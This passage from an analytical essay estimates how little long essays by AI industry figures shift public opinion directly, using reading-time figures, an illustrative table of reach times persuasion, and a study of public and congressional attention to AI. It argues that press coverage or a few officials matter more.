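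Amodei's name may still matter. The "policy expert" in the experiment was identified only by a number and had no reputation or commercial interest. More importantly, a famous author's main advantage is probably that people choose to read the text and journalists report on it, and the experiment removed this advantage by assigning people a message to read.

Length matters for the same reason. The online workers in the newspaper experiment spent an average of two to four minutes on an article. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, Amodei's 20,000-word essay "The Adolescence of Technology" takes nearly an hour and a half, and Aschenbrenner's 50,000 words take about three and a half hours. A long essay may more deeply persuade the few people who finish it, but most people who have heard of it will know it only from a summary.

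### How far one essay can move public opinion

An invented example shows how little an essay can change public opinion through its own readers. Suppose that a country has 150 million voters and that 2% of them, or 3 million, read an essay. If it persuades a tenth of its readers, 300,000 people change their minds:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

The first row of the table is an estimate by Coppock and colleagues for a very successful newspaper article in the United States. The other rows are invented.

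| Case | Share of the public reached | Share of those persuaded | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful newspaper article | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02 points |
| Very widely read essay | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points |
| The same essay, after half the effect fades | 2% | 5% | 0.1 points |
| The same essay, if it persuaded every reader | 2% | 100% | 2 points |
| News reports about the essay | 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |

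The 2% figure is generous. If all of the nearly 600,000 readers of Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" had been voters in this imaginary country, the essay would have moved opinion by 0.04 points. Pollsters could not detect changes this small, since a poll would need about 240,000 respondents to have a margin of error of 0.2 points.

A large effect must therefore come through press coverage or a few officials. In the example, news reports that persuade only one person in a hundred still persuade twice as many people as the essay does, because they reach twenty times as many. But the author loses control of the argument, since reporters choose which claims to repeat and often add a critic's reply.

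Some public discussion does seem to reach politicians. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages about AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. The public's attention to AI tended to come before that of Congress, but only when the public was discussing its economic aspects. The study was not an experiment, and something else, such as a news event, could have drawn both groups to the subject at slightly different times. The data also come from before ChatGPT, when few voters had used the technology.

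An essay can affect policy by persuading only a few officials. If all 25 members of a hypothetical committee read an essay that raised agreement by 12 percentage points, the effect found among Coppock's elites, an average of three members would change their minds, which could decide a close vote. Sometimes one legislator is enough, as with Marsha Blackburn and the 2025 moratorium. An essay that persuaded only her could have changed the outcome without visibly affecting the polls, though nothing suggests that one did.
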